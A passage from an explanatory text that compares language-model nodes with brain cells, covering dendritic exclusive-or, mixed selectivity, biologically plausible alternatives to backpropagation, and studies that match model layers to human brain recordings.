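Even if 896 nodes imitated a cell perfectly, the cell might not be able to learn everything those nodes can. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that only the first layer of their network corresponds to synapses that could change with experience. The other layers represent the fixed properties of the cell, whereas training can adjust every layer of an ordinary network.

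### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

Exclusive-or is a small test of what a single unit can compute. The unit should turn on if exactly one of its two inputs is on, and stay off otherwise. A plain node with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ can't do this. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so θ is at least 0. It must turn on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the node turns on when both inputs are on.

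A dendrite could avoid this problem if its response weakened when its input became too strong. Gidon et al. (2020) found such a response in living human tissue removed during surgery (*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*). They recorded a new kind of calcium spike in the dendrites of pyramidal cells, which was largest when the input only just reached the threshold and smaller for stronger inputs. When two inputs are each just strong enough to reach the threshold, either one alone produces a large spike, but both together produce a small one.

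The recordings establish the unusual spike, but the exclusive-or itself comes from a computer model based on them, as Li, Sun and Zang explain in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (2026). They simulated human cells of three shapes and gave each cell two groups of synapses. Either group alone made the cell fire, but both together kept the dendrite's voltage too high for further full-sized spikes, so the cell stayed silent. This worked whether the synapses were on one branch or spread over several, but it failed when all the synapses were active at the same instant.

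Li and colleagues used the earlier team's description of the calcium spike, so their results aren't independent evidence that living brains compute this way. Matthew Larkum, who helped discover the spike, said in comments republished by ECN Berlin that the researchers lacked information about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active. He also said that almost nothing was known about the same dendrites in other species.

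The contrast with artificial units is also smaller than people usually suggest, because the proof covers only plain nodes. Take a gated node and set both of its lists of input weights to (1, −1):

| Inputs | Activation |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 0 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.27 gives the right answer in all four cases. Most current language models use gated nodes, so a single node in them can compute exclusive-or, though by a different mechanism from the dendrite's.

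### Node, branch or group

A node may be more like a single branch, or dendrite, of a brain cell than like the whole cell. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes how Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict the output of a simulated pyramidal cell, with the first layer representing the dendrites and the second the cell body. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simulated human cell from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. On this view, a human cell would be a small network of about 25 nodes and an output.

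But a branch is only roughly like a node, and branches don't all do the same thing. In the model that Shapira and colleagues describe, one part of the dendrites computes exclusive-or, other parts compute "and", and the cell body computes "or". Beniaguev and colleagues needed four nodes to imitate one branch that had only nine synapses.

Other researchers compare groups of nodes with groups of brain cells. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* used artificial networks trained to recognise speech to predict the activity of brain cells in squirrel monkeys. Many of the predictions were better than those based directly on the frequencies in the sound. Each prediction used a weighted combination of the activations in a layer, so it did not match cells to individual nodes. Rotating the layer's activations would leave the predictions unchanged if the weights in the combination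 were adjusted to compensate. A good match between groups is therefore weak evidence about single nodes. Similar comparisons between language models and human brains raise further problems.

The right level of detail depends on the question. Neuroscientists sometimes use one equation to describe the activity of hundreds of thousands of cells (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022, *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*). Such models have helped to explain how activity is coordinated across the whole brain, but they can't show how individual cells and synapses interact.

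Two central parts of a transformer have no agreed counterpart in brain tissue at any of these levels. The first is weight sharing. In training, a model applies the same node to every position of a text in parallel. A brain cell can also handle one word after another with much the same synapses, but its state changes along the way. No known mechanism copies its synapses to other cells so that they can process other words at the same time.

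The second is attention, which keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token and compares the current query with all the keys. Researchers have proposed biological mechanisms that could do something similar, but none has general support. Psychologists also use the word "attention", but what they mean by it need not involve this calculation. A comparison limited to nodes and brain cells leaves out attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

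### Mixed selectivity and polysemantic nodes

Neuroscientists also find cells with no single obvious function. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues found such cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions (*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, 2013). The cells responded to mixtures of several aspects of a task, which the researchers called mixed selectivity.

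Such mixtures can be useful. Suppose one cell responds to red objects and another to moving ones. A later cell that adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold can detect "red or moving" and "red and moving", but not "exactly one of the two", for the same reason that a plain node can't compute exclusive-or. A third cell that responds only to red moving objects solves the problem:

exactly one = red + moving − 2 × (red and moving)

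There are 16 ways to sort the four possible situations into yes and no. The later cell can perform 14 of them with only the first two cells, and all 16 when the third is added.

The third cell's response has to be nonlinear. A cell whose activity was red + moving would add nothing, because the later cell can already compute that sum. Geometrically, the first two cells place the four situations in a plane, and the third moves one situation out of that plane. Rigotti and colleagues recorded cell activity in monkeys performing a memory task and showed that nonlinear mixing gives the activity of a group of cells more dimensions than pure or linear responses do, as *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains.

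Polysemantic nodes resemble cells with mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, but superposition would make them polysemantic for nearly the opposite reason. Superposition fits more features into the same nodes by overlapping features that rarely occur together, and the interference this causes is a drawback. The prefrontal cortex spreads a few variables, which are often present together, over many cells, and the mixing itself is useful. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also make information more reliable, even when no later cell needs the extra dimensions.

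Testing combinations of properties can distinguish a polysemantic node from a cell with nonlinear mixed selectivity. The polysemantic node that Bricken and colleagues described responds to any one of citations, English dialogue or Korean text. A cell with nonlinear mixed selectivity may respond much more strongly to a combination than to its parts. Suppose a node has an activation of 2 on French text and 1 on recipes. An activation of 3 on French recipes would indicate a linear mixture, and 8 would indicate a nonlinear one. Lists of the passages that most activate a node don't reveal this difference, because they don't vary the two properties separately.

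Mixed selectivity also occurs in artificial networks. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found that about 22 percent of the units in a network trained on a task with colours and motion responded to both the current rule and the stimulus. Whether a cell or unit counts as mixed also depends on which properties the researchers chose to vary. A cell that seems to mix "red" and "moving" might instead detect one thing, such as fire engines.

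### Does the analogy mislead researchers?

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, write that the word "neurons", along with the idea of vectors from physics, "proved a hindrance" to early research on model internals. A brain cell is a physical object that someone can touch and measure. They think researchers wrongly assumed that each position in a model's vectors must also be a real thing with its own meaning, and were then confused by nodes such as one in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars.

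The argument is mathematical as well as historical. In a network without nonlinear functions, one can change the directions that store concepts and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's behaviour. The individual entries of its vectors therefore have no special meaning, which is a good reason not to interpret single entries of the residual stream.

Nodes may be worth interpreting even if they don't resemble brain cells, because each node applies its nonlinear function separately. Suppose the sums at two ReLU nodes are 1 and −1, so their activations are 1 and 0. If someone rotates the pair of sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, it becomes (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The arithmetic therefore makes the nodes' own directions special. Solinsky and Pakhomov accept that activation functions concentrate some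 meaning in single nodes, but stress that many nodes remain polysemantic.

Their experiments support the use of features. With sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, they found features for plural nouns and plural verbs. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it choose plural verbs. Features for the singular had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. The results were similar in two larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B. But in that same Llama model, Arora and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the preference for the right verb with about 200 nodes, so nodes are also a useful unit of study, at least for this piece of grammar.

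Solinsky and Pakhomov also repeat the claim about 1,000 artificial neurons, and suggest that it explains why nobody can yet simulate the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 cells. At 1,000 nodes per cell, the simulation would need 302,000 nodes, slightly fewer than there are in the GPT-2 model that OpenAI's researchers tried to describe node by node. The obstacle must therefore be something other than the number of nodes, such as a lack of measurements of how the worm's cells affect one another.

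A simplified model is legitimate when the missing details don't affect the conclusion, and this has to be checked for each conclusion separately. When McCulloch and Pitts first drew the analogy, they didn't know whether an inhibitory input blocks a cell completely or only raises its threshold. They proved that this made no difference to which logical functions a network could compute, although the timing might differ. The argument for nonlinear mixing assumes only that a later cell adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so it holds for both brain cells and nodes. Dendrites, however, do affect the conclusion about exclusive-or. A single brain cell can compute it in the models built on recordings from human tissue, and the old belief that it can't depended on leaving the dendrites out.

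## Does the brain change its connections as training changes weights?

Brains learn largely by strengthening and weakening synapses, much as training raises and lowers weights. Neuroscientists know many chemical processes that can change a synapse, but not how the brain works out which synapses to change when, say, a pianist plays a wrong note. This is called the credit assignment problem, and backpropagation solves it for language models.

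### Why backpropagation looks implausible in living tissue

Soon after backpropagation became popular in 1986, researchers began to doubt that the brain uses it. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), the biologist Francis Crick called most of the new artificial networks unrealistic in important respects. In 1987, Stephen Grossberg had already raised the best-known objection, which researchers now call the weight transport problem.

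In the earlier one-node example, the node's error of −0.275 depended on its output weight of 0.5, so the correct changes to its input weights depended on that number too. In a brain, the output weight would be the strength of a synapse on a different cell, and there is no known way for that information to reach an input synapse. A second set of connections could carry the error back, but each would need the same strength as the matching forward connection. *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, by Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020), calls this symmetry implausible in biological brains. The strengths would also have to stay equal as learning changed them.

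Errors also need signs and exact sizes. A cell's firing rate can't be negative, so it can't directly represent −0.275. The cell could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, but if it normally fires twice a second, its rate can drop by only two spikes a second at most.

Training software runs the forward and backward passes separately, but a brain keeps receiving new input while it learns, which would also make backpropagation difficult. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, add that a neuron's spike has no well-defined slope for the chain rule to use.

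All these objections are to backpropagation, and a brain might estimate gradients in some other way. *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) notes that some neuroscientists have rejected gradient descent itself because backpropagation is implausible in the brain, although other methods can estimate gradients.

### What a synapse can do with local information

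A local rule uses only what is available at the synapse, such as the activity *x* of the sending cell and *y* of the receiving cell. The simplest is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

change in w = η × x × y

Here *w* is the strength of the synapse and η is a small constant. If *x* is 1 and the cell's response is *w*, every step makes *w* larger and it grows without limit. Oja's rule prevents this by subtracting a term that grows with the response:

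change in w = η × y × (x − yw)

In the same example, *w* settles at 1.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity also takes account of which cell fires first. If the two spikes are *t* milliseconds apart, then

change in w = +A × e^(−t/τ) if the sending cell fires first

change in w = −A × e^(−t/τ) if the receiving cell fires first

With τ at 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds between spikes gives 61 percent of the maximum change, and a gap of 40 gives 14 percent. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, points out that the original experiments used isolated pairs of spikes, with a second between pairs. With denser, more realistic activity, the result depends mainly on how much calcium enters the receiving cell, with a little weakening the synapse and a lot strengthening it.

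Neither rule depends on whether the animal's behaviour succeeded. A three-factor rule adds a signal *R*, such as a release of dopamine after an unexpected reward. Each synapse keeps a fading record of recent joint activity, called an eligibility trace, until the signal arrives:

trace ← λ × trace + x × y

change in w = η × R × trace

If the trace halves every second, a reward three seconds later has an eighth of the effect of an immediate one.

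The corresponding rule in backpropagation is −η × δ × x, where each node has its own δ, whereas *R* is the same for every cell it reaches. If one active cell helped to earn a reward and another hindered it, the rule that uses *R* strengthens the inputs to both. Over many attempts, the useful cell's activity will coincide with reward more often, but the difference is hard to detect when thousands of cells vary at once.

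Al Mubasher and Awad describe a compromise called e-prop, which combines local traces with a signal tailored to each cell. It has trained networks of simulated spiking cells to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, though less well than backpropagation did.

### Random feedback can still carry a useful error

In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) avoided weight transport by sending the error back through random weights unrelated to the forward ones. This method is now known as feedback alignment.

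A network with two weights shows why it can work. The input is 1, the first weight is *a*, the second is *b*, and the output *ab* should be 1. If *e* is 1 minus the output and the learning rate is 0.5, then

backpropagation: change in a = 0.5 × b × e

feedback alignment: change in a = 0.5 × B × e

both: change in b = 0.5 × a × e

The feedback weight *B* never changes. With *B* = 1 and an unhelpful starting value for *b*, feedback alignment gives:

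| Step | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 1.07 |

Backpropagation would have lowered *a* on the first step, because *b* is negative. The random feedback raises it, and the output briefly gets worse. But a positive *a* then pushes *b* upwards until *b* has the same sign as *B*, and from then on the feedback moves *a* in the right direction.

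In larger networks, researchers measure the angle between the weight changes a learning rule makes and those backpropagation would make. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* explains that two unrelated sets of changes to very many weights are about 90 degrees apart. At any angle below 90 degrees, small enough steps still reduce the loss.

### Settling on an answer before changing the weights

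In predictive coding, each layer of cells predicts the activity of the next, and separate cells represent the errors in these predictions. Learning has three steps:

1. The network receives an input, and the correct answer holds the output cells at their target values.
2. All the other cells adjust their activity to make the total squared error, called the energy, as small as possible.
3. Each synapse changes by η × the error at the receiving cell × the activity of the sending cell.

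Both quantities in the last step are available locally. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call the principle prospective configuration, because the cells first move towards the activity they should have after learning. The paper's example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury.

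Suppose the sight of the river activates one hidden cell, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all three weights are 1. If *h* is the hidden cell's activity, the energy is

½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²

This is smallest at *h* = 2/3. The smell is now stronger than the hidden cell predicts, so the network strengthens the smell connection while it weakens the other two. In the table, the learning rates are 0.1 for backpropagation and 0.25 for prospective configuration, which gives both methods the same improvement on sound:

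| After one update | Backpropagation | Prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|
| River to hidden cell | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Hidden cell to sound | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Hidden cell to smell | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Predicted sound (should be 0) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Predicted smell (should be 1) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation corrects the expectation about sound but makes the correct expectation about smell less accurate. Later updates would fix this error, but an animal may have to act before then.

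*An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* showed that predictive coding can also come close to backpropagation when the correct answer only nudges the output cells, so that activity in the other cells barely changes. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a recent computer model of cortical circuits in which the strength of the nudge is adjustable. Weak nudges change the connections much as backpropagation would, while strong ones pull activity towards a target.

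Song and colleagues also compared the two methods with human behaviour. In an earlier experiment, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. A blue background usually came with a push in one direction and a red background with a push in the other. When the "blue" push then occurred on a red background, people changed how they compensated on later blue trials. A small network trained by backpropagation doesn't do this, because its hidden cell for "blue" is inactive on the red trial and the weights leaving it get no gradient. In prospective configuration, the push partly activates that cell, so its weights change. The result suggests that people infer the situation before they learn from it. But researchers had already explained the data using other models with a similar inference, so the result is weaker evidence for predictive coding in particular.

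### How the alternatives perform on large tasks

Al Mubasher and Awad collected results on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers. Plain feedback alignment reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Methods that let the feedback weights change do much better. Kolen–Pollack learning, for example, gives each forward weight and its feedback partner the same changes and lets both decay. If each weight decays by 0.1 percent at every step, less than 1 percent of the original difference between the two remains after 5,000 steps.

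| Method | Test | Result | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.4% errors | 22.9% errors |
| Kolen–Pollack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.9% errors | 22.9% errors |
| Product Feedback Alignment, best version | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.3% correct | 69.7% correct |
| Direct feedback alignment | Small language model | Perplexity 52.0 or 93.3 | Perplexity 29.8 |

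The last row comes from Launay and colleagues, who trained a six-layer transformer on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through that layer's own random weights. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The three values correspond to losses of 3.95, 4.54 and 3.39.

The model with a perplexity of 52.0 used random feedback only between blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and ordinary backpropagation inside them. The other used random feedback for every layer, but still needed some backpropagation for the token embeddings and the attention values. So an alternative method has trained a language model, but only a small one, with worse results and some use of backpropagation.

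Predictive coding can now train deeper networks. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks. However, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) says it is unknown whether the method can train standard transformers. Letting the network's activities settle also takes a lot of computation. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matches backpropagation on either the full ImageNet task or large language models.

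This record is weaker evidence than O'Reilly claims that the cortex must approximate backpropagation. O'Reilly argues that nothing else is known to scale, but developers chose today's architectures, optimiser settings and chips because they work well with backpropagation. Adjusting the optimiser alone cut the perplexity of Launay and colleagues' better model from 95.0 to 52.0. A brain has different hardware and may not need a rule that works in a transformer. But anyone who proposes a local rule for the cortex still has to explain how it trains many layers.

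### Opposite signals for opposite cells

Several theories place the error signal in a pyramidal cell's apical dendrites, the branches that extend furthest from the cell body. These branches receive much of the feedback from other brain regions, while incoming sensory signals arrive closer to the cell body. This separation could let the cell keep errors apart from its ordinary activity without a separate backward phase.

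To test this, researchers need to know whether a given cell should become more or less active, and for most behaviour nobody knows. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved the problem by setting the rule themselves. They chose two groups of four or five cells in the cortex of each of six mice and connected their activity to a rotating pattern on a screen:

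control signal = average activity of group P+ − average activity of group P−

The mouse earned a reward when it turned the pattern to a target angle. With five cells in each group, one extra unit of activity in a P+ cell raises the signal by 0.2, while one in a P− cell lowers it by 0.2. A teaching signal like a gradient should therefore have opposite signs in the two groups, whereas a broadcast reward signal should have the same sign in both.

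The team used a microscope to record calcium, a marker of activity, near the cell body and further along the dendrite. For each cell, they worked out the usual size of the dendritic signal for a given signal near the cell body, then measured how far the actual dendritic signal differed from it. If the usual size is 10 and the actual size is 12, the difference is +2.

In all six mice, the two groups showed opposite departures. P+ dendrites were relatively more active while the pattern was turning towards the target, and P− dendrites were relatively more active while it was turning away. A classifier used the departures to predict, before each trial ended, whether it would succeed. Its accuracy was 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Over two weeks, the P− cells became less active while the P+ cells stayed as active as before.

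When the researchers then used light to switch on cells that inhibit the apical dendrites, the opposite signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. Nature published the study in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led the work, said in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* that broadcast signals such as dopamine work but are inefficient, because every cell gets the same signal.

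This is the best evidence so far that individual brain cells receive tailored teaching signals, but it doesn't show that the brain uses backpropagation. The signals reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking, not its size. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, or whether they change synapses or only help control activity from moment to moment. Inhibiting the dendrites also made the cells less active overall, which could have disrupted the task in other ways.

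The method can also pose many credit assignment problems in the same tissue. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, mice used the activity of a single cell to bring a reward within reach, while a microscope recorded hundreds of neighbouring cells. The researchers picked a new controlling cell for each session.

### Different rules within one cell

In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses in mice as they learned a new behaviour. The study, published in Science, found two rules in the same cells:

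- **Basal dendrites, near the cell body:** synapses grew stronger when they were active at the same time as the cell's own spikes.
- **Apical dendrites:** synapses grew stronger when they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses.

When the researchers stopped the cells from spiking, the basal synapses strengthened less, but the apical synapses were unaffected. The basal rule resembles Hebb's, while the apical rule doesn't need the cell to fire. In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Takaki Komiyama said the finding fundamentally changes our understanding of how the brain solves credit assignment.

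Solinsky and Pakhomov cite this study as evidence that learning in brain cells is much more varied than backpropagation. That is true of individual synapses, but two local rules could still be parts of one larger method, particularly if apical dendrites receive errors and basal dendrites receive ordinary input.

O'Reilly has a different proposal, in which no separate cells or branches carry the error. Connections in the cortex run in both directions, so when an outcome differs from a prediction, activity changes throughout the network. The change at each cell approximates its gradient, and a synapse could use it directly:

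change in w ≈ η × x × (y after the outcome − y during the prediction)

Jang, O'Reilly and two colleagues tested a version of this in June 2026. In brain tissue kept alive in a dish, they made pairs of connected cells fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds and then at the same or another rate for the next 100. They repeated each pattern ten times:

| First half | Second half | Synapse afterwards |
|---|---|---|
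| 25 spikes per second | 50 | Stronger |
| 50 | 25 | Weaker |
| 25 | 25 | No net change |
| 50 | 50 | No net change |

A simple Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening in the last row, where the cells were most active. The experiment is therefore evidence against that rule, and it supports O'Reilly's rule at the level of a synapse. It doesn't show that a living cortex produces the right sequences of activity, or that the differences amount to useful gradients across many regions.

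O'Reilly's theory seems to conflict with the dendritic signals that Francioni and colleagues found in layer 5 cells, but the two may concern different kinds of learning. He thinks that dendritic signals in layer 5 drive a separate, faster process in the cortex's output cells.

### A known rule and an unknown one

Developers know a language model's learning rule but still struggle to explain what training produced. The brain's rule is still unknown. *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* explains that researchers have to infer such rules from neural activity and behaviour because nobody can directly record the strengths of large numbers of synapses as they change. Discovering the rule would be a major advance, but experience with language models suggests that it wouldn't be enough to explain what a particular brain cell does.

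Language models also learn from far more text than people do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. K2-Horizon 32B trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, which is about 75,000 times as much text if a token is three-quarters of a word. The comparison leaves out everything people see, touch and do, as well as the brain structure they inherit, so it doesn't measure how efficient the brain's learning rule is.

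Models are worse than brains at learning one thing after another. Training on a new task can undo earlier learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a node adds up two weighted inputs, and both weights start at 0. Training it to output 1 for the inputs (1, 1) gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If it then learns to output 0 for (1, 0), the first weight falls to 0, and its output for (1, 1) drops from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, and training on the two in alternation would find them. Mixing different texts in every batch helps language models avoid forgetting in the same way.

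Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration reduced forgetting in a picture-sorting task that alternated between two sets of five kinds of clothing. Brains may also protect old knowledge by dividing learning between regions. In a long-standing theory that O'Reilly helped to develop, the hippocampus stores individual episodes quickly while the cortex learns general patterns slowly. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a fast process in the hippocampus, in which one prolonged rise in a dendrite's voltage is enough to strengthen synapses that were active within seconds of it.

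A language model can also use a new fact after seeing it once, if the fact is in its prompt. But this changes only its activations, and when the prompt is gone the weights are the same as before.

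## Do language models and brains process language in similar steps?

Although people and language models learn language in different ways, researchers can give both the same story, record the activity in each, and compare it word by word.

### Predicting brain activity from a model's activations

The usual method is an encoding model, a formula that predicts a brain recording from a language model's activations. It takes four steps:

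1. Volunteers read or listen to a text while researchers record their brain activity.
2. The researchers run the same text through a language model and save one layer's activations *x* for each word.
3. For each recording site, they find the weights *w* that best predict the signal from those activations.
4. They use the formula on text they left out of step 3 and compare its predictions with the recording.

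predicted signal = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

score = correlation between the predicted and recorded signals

If the predictions for four words are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the recorded values are 2, 1, 4 and 3, the score is 0.6. Researchers keep the formula linear so that it can't do much language processing of its own. A more powerful formula might derive a word's meaning from its spelling, and a high score would then be weak evidence about the language model.

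Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model's predictions couldn't reach a correlation of 1 with them. Researchers often divide a model's correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation the noise allows, called the noise ceiling. A correlation of 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.32 becomes 94 percent, although the model predicts only 9 percent of the variation in the recorded signal.

In a famous early study that used this kind of adjustment, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings in 2021. On some of the data, the best models came close to the estimated ceiling. Models that predicted text better also tended to predict brain activity better, as *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* (2023) recounts. In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and others reported two more parallels. Listeners' brain activity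 partly predicted the next word before they heard it, and increased after surprising words.

### How much of the score is about language?

In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three of the datasets from Schrimpf's study and found that much of the match had simpler explanations. One was the way researchers chose the test sentences. Brain signals drift slowly, so readings taken close together are alike. Suppose the signals for five successive sentences are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the researchers hold out the third for testing. A formula that can identify the neighboring sentences can predict 3 from their signals, 2 and 4, without using the third sentence's meaning.

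Earlier studies shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets, so test sentences often had close neighbours in the training data. With such splits, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the brain recordings better than the language models did. Holding out whole continuous passages largely removes this problem.

Other simple properties, such as the length of a sentence, can also raise the score. To allow for them, researchers compare the share of variation, R², that the formula predicts with and without the language model:

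model's own contribution = R²(simple features and model) − R²(simple features alone)

Suppose the model alone predicts 12 percent of the variation, simple features alone predict 10 percent, and the two together predict 13 percent. The model then adds only 3 percentage points to what the simple features predict.

Feghhi and colleagues applied this reasoning to recordings of people reading short passages. Sentence length, sentence position and a fixed vector for each word accounted for most of the trained models' score. Word senses and sentence structure added a little more. In 2025, Nima Hadidi, Feghhi and others reported that signals such as word position and the rate at which words arrive did about as well as trained models.

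Untrained models, whose weights are still random, are another useful control. They often score surprisingly well. A random network still gives different activations for different words and positions, and the fitted formula can use those differences. Some researchers took the scores as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like, but in Feghhi's analysis, untrained models contributed nothing beyond sentence length and position.

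Repeated words can also inflate the match between model and brain. If "monkey" occurs in both the training and the test text, the formula can learn the brain's usual response to that word. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* (2024) reports a stricter test on three patients who listened to a podcast. The researchers predicted the brain's response to a word they had left out entirely, using only its position relative to other words in the model's vector space. This worked in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language region, so repeated words don't explain all of the match. The predictions were better with vectors that reflect context than with fixed ones.

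Training brings language models closer to brain recordings, but not indefinitely. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through 300 billion tokens of training. The match with the brain tracked the models' knowledge of grammar more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning, both of which kept improving. Once the models surpassed human language proficiency, better next-word prediction no longer reliably came with a closer match.

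Researchers disagree about whether larger models match the brain better. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. But a larger model has more activations to put into the formula, which can raise the score by itself. When AlKhamissi's team used the same number of activations from every model, they found that size did not reliably predict how well a model matched the brain.

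### Successive layers and successive moments

Scores like these measure how well a model matches the brain overall. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, asked whether the model and the brain also go through their steps in the same order. Nine patients with epilepsy, who already had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The electrodes let the researchers track the timing of brain activity closely.

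For each electrode, the researchers fitted 7,728 formulas, one for each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers at each of 161 moments from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They then found when each layer best predicted the signal. The main analysis covered the 1,709 words for which GPT-2 XL's top prediction was correct.

| Brain region | Electrodes | Correlation between layer number and time of best prediction |
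|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | No clear order |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

In the last three regions, early layers best matched early brain activity and later layers matched later activity. The matches were most spread out in time in the temporal pole, where layer 1 best matched activity about 100 milliseconds before the word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after. The match before the word began could mean that the listener was predicting the word or that the brain was still processing earlier words, and Goldstein and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

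They did test another simple explanation. Early layers might mostly represent the previous word and late layers the current one, with a gradual blend in between. To imitate this, they made 10,000 sets of artificial layers:

artificial layer = (1 − s) × first layer + s × last layer

where *s* runs from 0 to 1. The real layers followed the timing of the brain significantly better than these blends. The researchers also built vectors from traditional linguistic categories for sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning. These predicted the recordings less well, and the order of the four levels did not match the brain's timing. Goldstein and colleagues note that other ways of encoding the categories might do better.

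Sentence length and slow drift could inflate all the scores without putting the 48 layers in order, so Feghhi's criticisms apply less to this result than to an overall score. But each layer adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and tend to match the brain at similar times. A test that treats the 48 layers as independent observations therefore exaggerates the certainty of the result. It is more reassuring that the pattern also held in an analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients, and in a second model, Llama 2. A random network with 48 layers would be a harder comparison than the artificial blends because, like the trained model, it transforms its input nonlinearly at every step.

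Even if the steps come in the same order, the model and the brain carry them out differently. The model passes a word through 48 layers, each with its own weights, while in the brain a similar sequence unfolds over time within a single region. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself, might therefore describe the brain better than a transformer does.

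### What single cells add

Each electrode in that study picked up the combined activity of many cells. Finer electrodes can record individual cells, and since 2025 several teams have compared such recordings with language models. Much of this work is on the hippocampus, which surgeons often have to monitor in patients with epilepsy.

In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of hippocampal cells while people listened to speech. Individual cells responded to words from several unrelated categories, much as polysemantic nodes do. But across the whole group of cells, words with similar vectors in a language model tended to produce similar patterns of activity, provided the vectors took account of context. What appears to be the full version of this study included ten patients and found that the responses reflected meaning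 even after the researchers accounted for sounds and grammar, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's October 2026 report in TechInsider.

*Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* (later published in the journal *Cell*) reports that individual brain cells in bilingual people often had different preferences in each language, but the distances between the firing patterns for words stayed similar. For example, two cells might fire 4 and 1 times for "dog", and 3 and 2 times for "cat". In Spanish, they might fire 1 and 4 times for "perro", and 2 and 3 times for "gato". Each cell fires more for one animal in English and for the other in Spanish, but the distance between the two animals' patterns is 1.4 in both languages. The paper reports the same kind of arrangement in mBERT, a multilingual language model.

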